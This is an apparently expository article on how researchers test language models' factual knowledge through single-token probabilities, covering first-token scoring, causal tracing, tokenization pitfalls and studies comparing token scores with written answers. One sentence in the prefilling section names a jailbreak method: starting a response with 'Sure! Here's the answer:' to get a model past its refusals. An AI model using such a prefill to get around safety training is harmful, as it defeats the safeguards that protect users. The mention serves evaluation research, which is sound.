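# Single-token factual tests and how language models commit to multi-token answers

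## What a single-token factual test measures

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token, the unit the model reads and writes, can be a word, part of a word, a character or a punctuation mark. To find out which facts a model has stored, researchers usually give it a question or an unfinished sentence and look at what comes next, very often at just one token. That token may be the whole answer, the beginning of a longer answer, or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A single-token test is any factual test whose result depends on the model's probabilities for one token.

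The answers people get from these models are usually longer than one token. Most names take several tokens, and many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The question is when a result about one token also holds for the answer the model gives.

### From a sentence to a list of probabilities

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) includes the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". The right continuation is "Seattle".

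A program called a tokenizer first cuts the sentence into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model used in much of the early work, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and "Seattle" is common enough to be one of them. The model then returns only the probability that each of these tokens comes next. To get text, some procedure has to pick a token, add it to the prompt and run the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. If that token is "Seattle", the next run gives probabilities for the token after it.

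Inside the model, each token of the prompt has its own vector, 1,600 numbers long in the largest GPT-2. The vector passes through a stack of layers (48 of them in that model), and each layer adds two things to it. An attention block adds information from earlier positions in the text. A feed-forward block, usually called an MLP, adds the result of a computation on that position alone. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, call the running total the residual stream. For position $i$ and layer $l$,

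$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, the unembedding, to get one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to one. In the Space Needle prompt the final position is the word "of", so whatever the model has stored about the tower's location must reach that position before it can affect the prediction.

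Every layer writes into the same vector, so a researcher can apply the unembedding matrix before the final layer. The blogger nostalgebraist did so in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called the method the logit lens. Applied to GPT-2's middle layers, it often gave sensible guesses at the next token. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", the guess was "oreceptor" at one layer and the correct "oregressive" at a later one. nostalgebraist warned that the lens reveals only part of what the activations contain. The lens also always returns a ranking of single tokens, however long the answer is.

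Without precautions, a single-token test may measure the wrong token, because a model's response does not always begin with the answer. An instruction-tuned model, which has been further trained to respond to requests, may open with "Sure" or a refusal, as Wang, Ma and colleagues note in *My Answer is C*. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that base models, which have learned only to continue text, also frequently began with a narrating token when given a bare question. They therefore put three solved questions in front of every prompt, and they accepted a model for study only if more than 70% of its fully correct responses began with a token that starts an accepted answer. All their models exceeded 94%.

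### Four forms of the test

The cleanest form of the test uses only facts whose answers are one token long. Google DeepMind's interpretability team used this form to study how Pythia 2.8B, an open base model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. The possible answers were " baseball", " basketball" and " football", each a single token. The team kept 1,500 athletes for whom the model put more than half its probability on the right sport. Random guessing would give the right answer for about a third of the athletes the model didn't know. The team set the 50% threshold to exclude most of these lucky guesses, but it can still let some through. A larger limitation is coverage, because a dataset of one-token answers can include sports, countries and languages but very few book titles or people's full names.

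First-token scoring drops the length limit and judges a longer answer by its first token. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) defends this practice unusually explicitly. One of its classification tasks used the labels "objective" and "subjective", and LLaMA's tokenizer splits "subjective" into "subject" and "ive". Once the label had appeared in the prompt, the probability of "ive" after "subject" was 0.9998, so scoring only "subject" lost practically nothing. This defence works only if no other candidate answer starts with the same token and the rest of the answer almost certainly follows. A task with two labels, both visible in the prompt, easily meets these conditions, but an open factual question often doesn't. For example, "Adam" starts both Adam Smith and Adam Levine, so a model that gives "Adam" a high probability may go on to produce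 either name.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, dealt with this by choosing their facts carefully. They kept answers whose first token mostly identifies them and left out those whose first token is a single character. They also avoided synonyms such as "football" and "soccer", and prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is in", which "Paris" and "France" both complete correctly. This left 106 prompts covering ten relations.

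Multiple-choice tests also reduce the answer to one token. The tester prints the question with its options, such as A for Portland and B for Seattle, and compares the probabilities of the letters. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), the paper behind the MMLU benchmark, collected such questions across 57 tasks. Letters are convenient because tokenizers encode each one as a single token, as *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found for A to J in every main tokenizer. But the model only has to recognise Seattle on a list, and it must also match the options to their letters. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed evaluation standard, therefore supports a second layout for smaller base models, which scores the text of each option separately as a continuation of the question. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) tests a family of open models in both layouts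 and counts the better result. A small model's poor score on letters is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the facts.

Teacher-forced scoring covers every token of a longer answer, but one at a time. The tester supplies the correct answer and reads off the probability of each token given the correct tokens before it. *JET* (2026) writes this as

$$p_t = p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ the part of the supplied answer that precedes token $t$. Suppose the answer is "Saint Petersburg", and the model on its own would have begun with "Moscow". Teacher forcing puts "Saint" in place anyway and then measures how probable "Petersburg" is. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the exact probability of the full string. Many evaluations instead report the share of tokens that the model ranks first, and then each verdict concerns one token after a beginning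 that the model might never have written. Scores of this kind can make a model with edited facts look better than the text it generates.

### Why one token

Researchers use single-token tests partly because they take little compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a fixed answer takes one forward pass (one run of the network), while generating an answer takes one pass per token. Comparing one-token candidates takes even less compute, because a single pass over the Space Needle prompt gives the probability of Seattle, Portland and every other one-token city. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes the extra candidates as coming "for free".

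Free text is also harder to grade. A model might write "Seattle, Washington", "downtown Seattle, near the waterfront", or a paragraph that mentions both Seattle and Tacoma, and somebody has to decide which answers count. A single-token test avoids that decision because the token either matches or it doesn't, though this advantage is smaller in practice than it sounds, at least for benchmarks. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three implementations of the same MMLU test. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) switched from token probabilities to reading the letter the model writes, because many commercial interfaces, including Claude 3's, did not supply probabilities.

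For people who study the insides of models, the best reason to use single-token answers is probably that the answer's score can be split into parts. The final vector is a sum of everything the layers added, and the unembedding is a linear map, so the logit of "Seattle" is also a sum, with one term for each attention head and each MLP. (Normalization steps complicate this slightly.) Researchers can use these terms to see which components pushed "Seattle" up, a technique called direct logit attribution. Chughtai and colleagues used it on Pythia 2.8B and found some heads that promote facts about the subject whatever the prompt is about, and others that promote, for example, many countries whatever the subject is. The right answer gets the highest logit because both groups raise it. A three-token answer would have three such sums at three positions, and the later two would depend on text already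 written.

### LAMA, CounterFact and the dissection of recall

Single-token factual testing goes back to LAMA, the probe that Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*. They turned facts from sources such as Wikidata into sentences with a blank ("Dante was born in ___") and used each model to rank candidate tokens for the blank. They counted a model as knowing a fact if it could predict the missing object in such a sentence. The best model they tested was BERT-large, which fills blanks using the text on both sides. It ranked the right token first for 32.3% of the 34,039 facts in the largest collection, and in its top ten for around 60%.

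Petroni and colleagues tested only single-token answers and listed multi-token answers as "an open challenge". Generating several tokens requires extra settings, such as how many candidate strings to keep and how to correct for length, and they argued that these "obscure the knowledge we are trying to measure". That was a fair argument in 2019, since a tester who gives BERT three blanks has already revealed the length of the answer. But the restriction also limited which facts they could test. They left out two of the five relations in one source because the answers mostly ran to several tokens, and they had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared.

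Even with one-token answers, the marking was stricter than the word "knows" suggests, because the model's top-ranked token had to match the dataset's correct ("gold") answer exactly. For "English bulldog is a subclass of ___", the gold answer is "dog", but BERT-large ranked "dogs" first and "dog" third, which counts as a miss. It also missed the party of the Australian politician Gordon Scholes, because it ranked "Labour" first and the gold answer is "Labor".

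ParaRel added paraphrased prompts to LAMA's facts, according to *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023), and Meng and colleagues built their dataset, CounterFact, from ParaRel. CounterFact tests methods that edit a model's stored facts. Each of its 21,919 records pairs a true fact with a false replacement. An edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris counts as successful if the model then gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Seattle", even if a third token is more probable than both. Further prompts check paraphrases and neighbouring subjects. Meng and colleagues also scored freely generated text and had 15 volunteers compare samples, so they did not rely on token probabilities alone.

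Their other contribution, causal tracing, locates where in the network a fact comes from. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Space Needle prompt normally, and the researcher saves all the internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, random noise goes into the vectors for "The Space Needle" at the input, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
3. In the restoration run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back a single clean vector, at one position and one layer, and measures how much of the lost probability returns.

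Over 1,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct object token an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted one. Restoring one vector at layer 15, over the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. MLPs accounted for most of the effect at that position, although *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers matter more there in models based on Qwen. Meng and colleagues counted these facts as known because GPT-2 XL names the right object under greedy decoding, yet in the clean run almost three quarters of the probability was on other tokens, on average.

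Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then studied how the information moves through the model. For each of two models, GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completes correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to other parts of the prompt at chosen layers. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the predicted token by up to 60%, and blocking attention to the remaining words at somewhat earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. From these and further experiments, they proposed a three-step account in which early MLPs gather many attributes of the subject at its last token, the relation ("is located in the city of") reaches the last position of the prompt, and attention heads there extract the attribute that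 fits.

Geva and colleagues call the predicted token the attribute even when it is only the start of a name, such as "Wash" for "Washington". Their blocking experiment therefore measures how these models arrive at "Wash". It does not measure how they then produce "Washington" rather than "Washburn".

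## How the probability of a first token relates to the probability of an answer

"Wash" can lead to "Washington" or "Washburn", so its probability has to cover both. The chain rule of probability makes this exact. For a question $x$ and an answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$,

$$P(y_1 \dots y_n \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots p(y_n \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{n-1}).$$

An answer can't be more probable than its first token, because each later token multiplies the probability by at most 1. If "Wash" has a probability of 0.05, then "Washington" split into tokens starting with "Wash" has a probability of at most 0.05. A probable first token doesn't guarantee a probable answer, because the same token can begin a different answer, as with "Adam".

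The first token's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every text that begins with it. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) calls such a sum a prefix probability. First-token scoring therefore measures the combined probability of all answers that begin with that token, and the gold answer may account for only a small part of it.

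### New York, New Jersey or Boston

Suppose a question asks for a place in the United States. The model gives "New" a probability of 0.45 and "Boston" 0.40, and the other 0.15 is spread over other tokens. After "New", it gives "York" 0.6 and "Jersey" 0.4. Assume for now that each answer stops there. The whole answers then have these probabilities:

- New York: 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27
- New Jersey: 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18
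- Boston: 0.40

"New" is the most probable first token, but Boston is the most probable answer. Greedy decoding takes "New", then "York", and has no way back to Boston. The verdict on the model depends on the method and on which answer the dataset marks as gold:

| Gold answer | First-token scoring (top token: "New") | Greedy decoding (writes "New York") | Whole-answer ranking (top answer: Boston) |
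|---|---|---|---|
| New York | right | right | wrong |
| New Jersey | right | wrong | wrong |
| Boston | wrong | wrong | right |

The New Jersey row is an error because first-token scoring gives credit for an answer that greedy decoding doesn't write and that isn't the most probable of the three. The other two rows are harder to call errors, because greedy decoding and ranking measure different things and neither determines the model's "real" answer. Greedy decoding produces "New York" every time, whereas sampling from the model's unmodified probabilities produces Boston about 40 times in 100, New York 27 times and New Jersey 18 times.

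The same gap appears whenever a tester scores text that the model didn't write. *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025) derives it for tests of whether models use a person's stated pronouns. The probability-based test puts each candidate pronoun into a fixed sentence and picks the most probable complete sentence. That score multiplies the pronoun's own probability by the probability of all the words after it. A model generating text chooses the pronoun before any later words exist, so only the pronoun's own probability affects the choice. A pronoun can therefore score highest in the test even though the model is more likely to generate a different one, as happens with Boston.

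Sampling adds another source of disagreement. Subramonian and colleagues show that the probability of a sampled pronoun differing from the test's choice is at least one minus the top pronoun's share of the total pronoun probability. If three pronouns have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, sampling and the test disagree at least half the time, even when both use the same model.

### Where an answer ends

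The example assumed that the answer stops after "New York". In practice the model might continue with "City", or with "er" to make "New Yorker". The product of the two token probabilities is therefore a prefix probability, the total probability of all answers that begin with "New York". The probability of "New York" alone is that product multiplied by the probability that the answer ends there.

Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, worked this out for single words. GPT-2 and Pythia use tokenizers that attach the space to the start of a word. After the token " mark", the word may be finished or may turn into "marker", and only the next token settles which. For a word $w$ with tokens $s_w$ in a context $c$, the corrected probability is

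$$p(w \mid c) = p(s_w \mid c) \cdot \frac{\sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid c, s_w)}{\sum_{s \in B} p(s \mid c)},$$

where $B$ contains every token that begins a new word, plus the end of the text. The numerator is the probability that the word stops after $s_w$. The denominator is there because the last word of the context might also have continued. Suppose " mark" has a probability of 0.10, a new word follows it 80% of the time, and the denominator is 1. The word "mark" then has a probability of 0.08, and "marker" and its relatives have the other 0.02.

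The correction adds almost no computation, since a single pass of the model supplies both sums. It is mostly unnecessary with tokenizers that mark the ends of words. Pimentel and Meister found that many recent studies of human reading had left it out. When they repeated two analyses with the correction, the measured values changed significantly but the conclusions held.

Requiring a word boundary after "New York" still doesn't exclude "New York City", because "City" starts a new word. A tester who wants exactly "New York" has to include the probability of a full stop, a line break or whatever else ends the answer. If the dataset also accepts "New York City", the uncorrected prefix probability is arguably the better number. But the two strings can't then be separate candidates, because the probability of "New York" already includes that of "New York City". For this reason, Wiegreffe, Finlayson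 and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, assume that no answer option is a prefix of another, which ensures that the options' probabilities add up to at most 1.

### One answer in several forms

When an answer shares its first token with other answers, that token's probability makes the answer look more probable than it is. Testers can also underestimate an answer's probability if the model can write it in several ways and they count only one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this second problem. Probabilities sum to 1, so any probability the model gives to one wording is unavailable to the others.

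The paper's main example is the question of what a human should use to submerge himself in water, with the options "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't an option. "Whirlpool bath" gets little probability because the phrase is rare, so "Puddle" can score higher. In another example, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" first when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

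The direct remedy is to add up the forms. If $G$ is the set of all strings that express an answer, then

$$P(G \mid x) = \sum_{z \in G} P(z \mid x).$$

This is the probability that the model gives the answer in any wording, which is the quantity people want for most questions about knowledge. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the tester rarely knows every member of $G$.

They also found a way to tell when the missing forms don't matter. Add up the probabilities of the listed options and call the total $M$. All the unlisted forms together can have at most $1 - M$. If

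$$1 - M < P(\text{top option}) - P(\text{second option}),$$

then no assignment of the leftover probability can change the winner. In the New York example $M$ is 0.85, which leaves 0.15. Boston leads New York by only 0.13. If nearly all of the leftover belonged to "NYC" and similar forms, New York would have up to 0.42 and would overtake Boston. So the whole-answer ranking in the table is safe only if those other forms have less than 0.13 between them.

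Putting the options in the prompt raises $M$ because it shows the model their exact wording. When the prompt also included two solved examples, instruction-tuned models met the condition on at least 95% of questions in each of three datasets. Accuracy didn't always rise with $M$, and for some base models it fell substantially. This is good evidence against surface form competition being the main reason for low scores on such tests, since a model can still pick the wrong option when the competition is gone.

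Studies that sum over an answer's forms differ in what they sum. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) adds the probabilities of the forms' first tokens. This takes little compute, but it brings back the shared-prefix problem, because the probability of "St" includes both "St. Petersburg" and "St. Louis". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, sum the probabilities of complete phrases and then rescale the candidate answers' totals to add up to 1. The result measures the model's preference among the listed answers in the listed wordings, not how likely the model is to give any of them. If "yes" has a probability of 0.02 and "no" has 0.01, rescaling turns them into 0.67 and 0.33.

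### Correcting for length and for rare wording

Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no larger than 1, so long answers tend to lose to short ones. Many evaluations therefore average the log-probabilities over the answer's tokens:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Length normalisation ranks answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. Perplexity, another common score, is the inverse of that mean and gives the same ranking when both are computed over the same tokens.

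In the New York example, the scores become $\sqrt{0.27} \approx 0.52$ for New York, $\sqrt{0.18} \approx 0.42$ for New Jersey, and 0.40 for Boston, which is unchanged because it has a single token. Boston is the most probable of the three answers but now ranks last, behind New Jersey, which the model would write less than half as often. The three scores also add up to 1.34, so they can't be the probabilities of three competing answers.

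Averaging over tokens is reasonable if the tester doesn't want the result to depend on how the tokenizer splits names, since it may cut one name into five pieces and leave another whole. Subramonian and colleagues use perplexity partly because tokenizers break up unfamiliar pronouns such as "xe" and its other forms. But averaging also favours answers with predictable words. Once a model has written most of a long title, the remaining words may be nearly certain, and each of them raises the average. The first token, where the model may have chosen between very different answers, becomes one term among many. Zhang and colleagues have a simpler reason not to normalise, which is that they want the probability of the complete phrase, not an average.

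Holtzman and colleagues proposed another correction, which they call domain conditional pointwise mutual information. It divides the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

For one dataset of common-sense questions, the neutral text was "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is improbable after that text too, so its rarity largely cancels out. The score measures how much the question raises the answer's probability.

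None of these scores wins everywhere. With the largest GPT-3 model, the accuracies that Holtzman and colleagues report include the following:

| Dataset | Raw probability | Length-normalised | Divided by neutral-text probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
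| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The same model answers the same OpenBookQA questions in all three columns, so 33% and 58% can't both measure what it knows. Wiegreffe and colleagues also doubt that the division fixes surface form competition. Dividing by the neutral probability is mathematically the same as choosing the answer that makes the question most probable. An answer that fits many questions then gets a lower score, because those questions compete with one another for probability. The result need not match the sum over forms. In their experiments, the division helped when the prompt didn't show the options, and generally hurt the models that benefited from seeing them.

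### Spaces and token boundaries

All of this assumes that the tester has the right tokens, which can depend on a single space. In the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3.1, "D" is token 35 and " D", with a leading space, is token 423. The right token for answer D is " D" after a multiple-choice prompt that ends in "Answer:", and "D" after one that ends in "Answer: ", with a trailing space. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found published work using both conventions, and the choice alone changed accuracy by up to 11%.

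Vieira and colleagues show how much a trailing space can change a single probability. After "In the kingdom of the blind, the", GPT-2 gives the token " one" a probability of 0.98 and completes the proverb. Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowers the probability of "one" to 0.0000005, and greedy decoding continues with "ills of the world are seen". The model still encodes the proverb, but its training text almost always had the space and the word fused into one token, so a separate space followed by "one" was rare. A trailing space after "The Space Needle is located in the city of" could lower the probability of "Seattle" in the same way.

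A common fix, token healing, removes the last token of the prompt and has the model generate a new one that begins with the removed characters. This works for the proverb but not for "Hello, worl", which GPT-2 still continues as "Hello, worlwide", because the tokenizer splits the unfinished word into pieces and removing one of them is not enough. The exact solution is to weight every token sequence whose text begins with the prompt by its probability. There are 36,608 such sequences for "Hello, worl", but the one that spells "Hello, world" in its usual tokens has about 98% of the weight, so keeping only the most probable sequences is a good approximation.

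### Several splits of the same string

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. As *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes it, the tokenizer starts from single bytes and applies a fixed list of merges in a fixed order, so the same text always gives the same tokens. However, different token sequences can produce the same text. *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a vocabulary of "a", "ab", "b", "c", "ca" and "cab". The string "cab" can be one token, or c/a/b, ca/b or c/ab. A model gives each of these some probability, and the full probability of the string is their sum. Researchers call computing this sum marginalising over tokenizations. A first-token test that looks only at the token "cab" misses the probability of the other three.

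The number of splits grows exponentially with length, so summing the probabilities of every split is infeasible for long texts. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling splits, favouring the more probable ones. For GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM, using only the default split instead of this estimate usually changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%. The gap reached 2% for transcribed speeches and 1.3% for Basque.

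Those figures are averages over long passages, so the error for a single name can be much larger. For about 90% of the words in the Wikipedia sample, the default split accounted for more than 99.9% of the estimated probability. For 0.7% of them, including "temnospondyls" and "Pugong", it accounted for less than half. The problem is negligible for a test about capitals and sports, but a test about obscure species or foreign surnames may underestimate the probability of some correct answers by a factor of two or more.

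Researchers disagree about what to do with the other splits. *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) argues for summing over all splits, because the sum better represents what the model can do without the tokenizer's constraint. In *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), Vieira, Liu and colleagues treat probability on the other splits as a mistake, because those sequences never occur in training data. They remove it and rescale the rest. Rescaling the whole distribution doesn't change how answers rank, since it multiplies the probability of every default split by the same number, but summing can. The sum is the right choice for predicting what a reader will see on the screen, because "ca" followed by "b" looks exactly like "cab".

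### First tokens of one character or less

How much a first token reveals also depends on its length. Ruscio and Thompson measured the first tokens of gold answers under the tokenizers of three model families. In English, first tokens averaged between 3.06 and 3.84 characters, but for 20% to 31% of questions the first token was a single character. If a tokenizer starts a name with "S" alone, first-token scoring can't distinguish Seattle from Sydney or Stockholm.

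In Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Chinese and Korean, between 38% and 94% of first tokens were single characters. Answers in these languages were also longer, averaging 4.9 to 6.5 tokens, compared with 3.6 to 4.7 in English and Spanish. Single-character tokens aren't entirely comparable across scripts, because a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. But even a Chinese character can fit more than one answer. Beijing (北京) and Hokkaido (北海道) begin with the same character, so a tokenizer that separates the characters gives them the same first token.

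A token can even be smaller than a character. Computers store most Chinese, Japanese and Korean characters as three bytes, and *Bit-level BPE* (2025) notes that many of these characters share their first byte. Korean syllables begin with one of only four. When a tokenizer has no token for a rare syllable, the first token may be just that byte, which identifies little more than the script. Such splits can be common with small vocabularies. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) trained a 32,000-token vocabulary mainly on Chinese and found that it split 10.7% of the Korean characters in running text into three or more pieces. *BPE Stays on SCRIPT* (2025) reports a Thai tokenizer with 42,831 tokens that mix whole characters with fragments of others, so the first token can end partway through a character. Results from first-token scoring in English therefore shouldn't be applied to other scripts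 without checking the tokens.

### When the first token is enough

Let $f$ be the first token of an answer, and let $r$ be the probability that the model, after writing $f$, completes the answer and stops. The answer's probability is $p(f) \cdot r$. Whether $p(f)$ alone is enough depends on what the tester wants to know.

1. **The answer's probability.** The first token gives it exactly only if $r$ is 1. That was very nearly so for the label "subjective", but for New York $r$ is 0.6, so the first token overstates the answer by two thirds.
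2. **What greedy decoding will write.** If $f$ is not the top token, greedy decoding can't produce that string, and the negative verdict is final. A positive verdict is exact only if every later token of the gold answer, and then the end of the answer, also ranks first.
3. **Which of two answers is more probable.** The first tokens give the right order if the lead of one first token is larger than any opposite lead in $r$. "New" is 1.125 times as probable as "Boston", but Boston's $r$ is 1.67 times New York's, so the order reverses.

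If a complete answer has more than half of the probability, each of its tokens must also have more than half at its own position, because a product of probabilities can't exceed any of its factors. Greedy decoding therefore produces that answer, which is also the most probable one. First-token scoring correctly accepts it if it is the gold answer, but wrongly accepts it if the gold answer is a different one with the same first token. For example, a model that strongly prefers New York would be marked correct when the dataset's answer is New Jersey.

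These conditions apply to one surface form in one tokenization. If the dataset accepts several forms, the tester has to add up the probabilities of their distinct first tokens, and each token must lead only to the accepted answer. Single-token option letters come closest to meeting these conditions, because no two share a beginning and the prompt fixes how to write them. Once the tester has accounted for the leading space, the result is essentially exact, but only for the letter.

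## The same models scored by first token and by full text

A model that ranks C highest among four option letters may still write "The answer is A". Researchers check for this with paired scoring. They score the same model on the same questions twice, once from token probabilities and once from the text the model writes, and compare the results.

### Letters and written answers in 2024

In *My Answer is C* (2024), Wang and colleagues scored six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families both ways. They recorded the most probable option letter at the first position, then let the model respond and used a trained classifier to identify the option it had chosen. The mismatch rate, which is the share of questions on which these two answers differ, ranged on MMLU from 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B to 51.4% for Llama2-7b-Chat.

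Llama2-7b-Chat scored 34.9% by first token and 41.0% by full text, a gap of only six points, although the two methods picked different answers to half the questions. Many of these mismatches don't affect accuracy because both answers are wrong. Others cancel out because each method is right on some questions that the other gets wrong. Similar accuracy scores are therefore poor evidence that the first token predicts what the model will write.

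Wang and colleagues also used 414 survey questions about public issues, where refusals made the mismatch worse. One of their prompts showed the expected format with a dummy question whose options were "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C". With this prompt, Llama2-70b-Chat's most probable letter was C on about 85% of the questions, compared with 32.1% when it was only told to start with a single letter. Its written answers were much more evenly spread. The letter probabilities apparently reflected the dummy example more than the model's response to the question.

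Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, added Google's Gemma and reported these MMLU results:

| Model | First-token accuracy | Text accuracy | Mismatch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7b-Inst | 30.2% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| Llama2-7b-Chat | 34.9% | 43.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama2-13b-Chat | 40.2% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 10.2% |

Scored by first token, Gemma did barely better than guessing among four options. It usually began its response by repeating "Answer:", so the letter only came at the third token. Mistral usually began with the letter, as the prompt requested, and its first-token and full-text scores are almost the same.

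Reading Gemma's letter at the third position instead made the results slightly more stable, but still less stable than the written answers. When the researchers shuffled the options, Gemma's first-token choice varied more than its written choice (an entropy of 0.87 against 0.56, where 0 means the same choice every time). For Mistral, both values were 0.52. The written answer has a clear advantage only for models whose first token often disagrees with it.

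### Prefilling the start of the response

These are small models from 2023 and early 2024, and later work explains more about why the scores differ. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two failures. In first-token misalignment, the most probable token isn't an option, such as the "I" of "I believe the answer is A". In first-token misinterpretation, the token looks like an option but is really part of the wording, such as the first "A" in "A possible answer could be C". Standard scoring hides the first failure because it compares only the option letters, so it always selects one of them.

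Their remedy is prefilling. The tester starts the model's response with a phrase, as if the model had written it, and reads the next token. They used "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The technique comes from attacks on safety training, in which an opening such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" gets a model to write something it would otherwise refuse to.

Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token on MMLU was an option letter for only 9.5% of questions without prefilling and 99.3% with it. With prefilling, far fewer different tokens followed the letter, which suggests that "A" was less often the English article. When only the option letters were compared, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, so the model's ranking of the letters was informative even without prefilling, when its most probable token was usually something else. Gemma-2-9B's MMLU score rose much more with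 prefilling, from 33.9% to 72.1%.

All eight models improved on average over the 14 benchmarks, but Gemma-7B fell from 77.5% to 64.3% on Moral Stories, a test of moral decisions, and Phi-4's top token was still not a letter on most MMLU questions. Telling the model in the question to answer only with an option helped less consistently than prefilling.

Prefilling makes the next token much more likely to be an answer, but not necessarily the answer the model would have given on its own. Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled accuracy often matched or exceeded the accuracy of free responses. This is encouraging, but the Llama 2 results show that accuracies can be similar even when many individual answers differ. Prefilling also prevents the model from reasoning before it answers.

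Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more extreme misalignment in newer models. Their prompt quotes a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. It then asks how many of 100 readers would answer correctly, and the model must choose 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one case, Qwen3-4B gave "A" a first-token probability of almost 1 and the five numbers a combined probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². When it wrote freely, it produced "A" and then "50". A program that reads only the probabilities of the five numbers at the first position still returns a forecast, even though the model is answering the quoted question there.

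The researchers measured these forecasts by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure (chance is 0.5). Three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49, which rose to 0.62 after they prefilled "Out of 100 such readers, about".

Guo and colleagues propose adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens as a check. A low total is a good reason to look at the text, but it doesn't prove the score useless. They also studied P(True), a method of asking a model whether its own answer is true. On 500 trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically had less than a ten-millionth of the probability in the Qwen3 models. Comparing the two probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.86. The default version in lm-polygraph, a widely used library, uses only the probability of "True" and did worse than chance.

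### One space and a different winner

Two first-token scores of the same model can also differ. *Mind the Gap* scored 15 models on MMLU with the space before the answer letter either in the prompt or inside the letter's token. With the space in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct came first with 82.31%, ahead of Qwen 2.5 72B with 81.93%. With the space inside the token, Qwen led Llama by 83.24% to 82.60%. The two models' scores were close either way, so the reversal mostly shows that leaderboards can't rank models half a point apart. On HellaSwag, though, moving the space changed the same Qwen model's score by over 11 points.

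The space also affected calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The study measures calibration error by grouping answers by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For Gemma 3 4B, this error fell from 7.40% to 1.74% when the space was part of the letter's token. Calibration improved for most models but got slightly worse for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

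*Mind the Gap* recommends keeping the space with the letter because accuracy was higher for every model. This is sensible, but higher accuracy doesn't establish that the model would write the letter chosen this way. The choice of convention mattered less when the model reasoned first. Llama 3.1 8B then scored 69.64% and 70.11% under the two conventions, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

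### Newer models and the effect of reasoning

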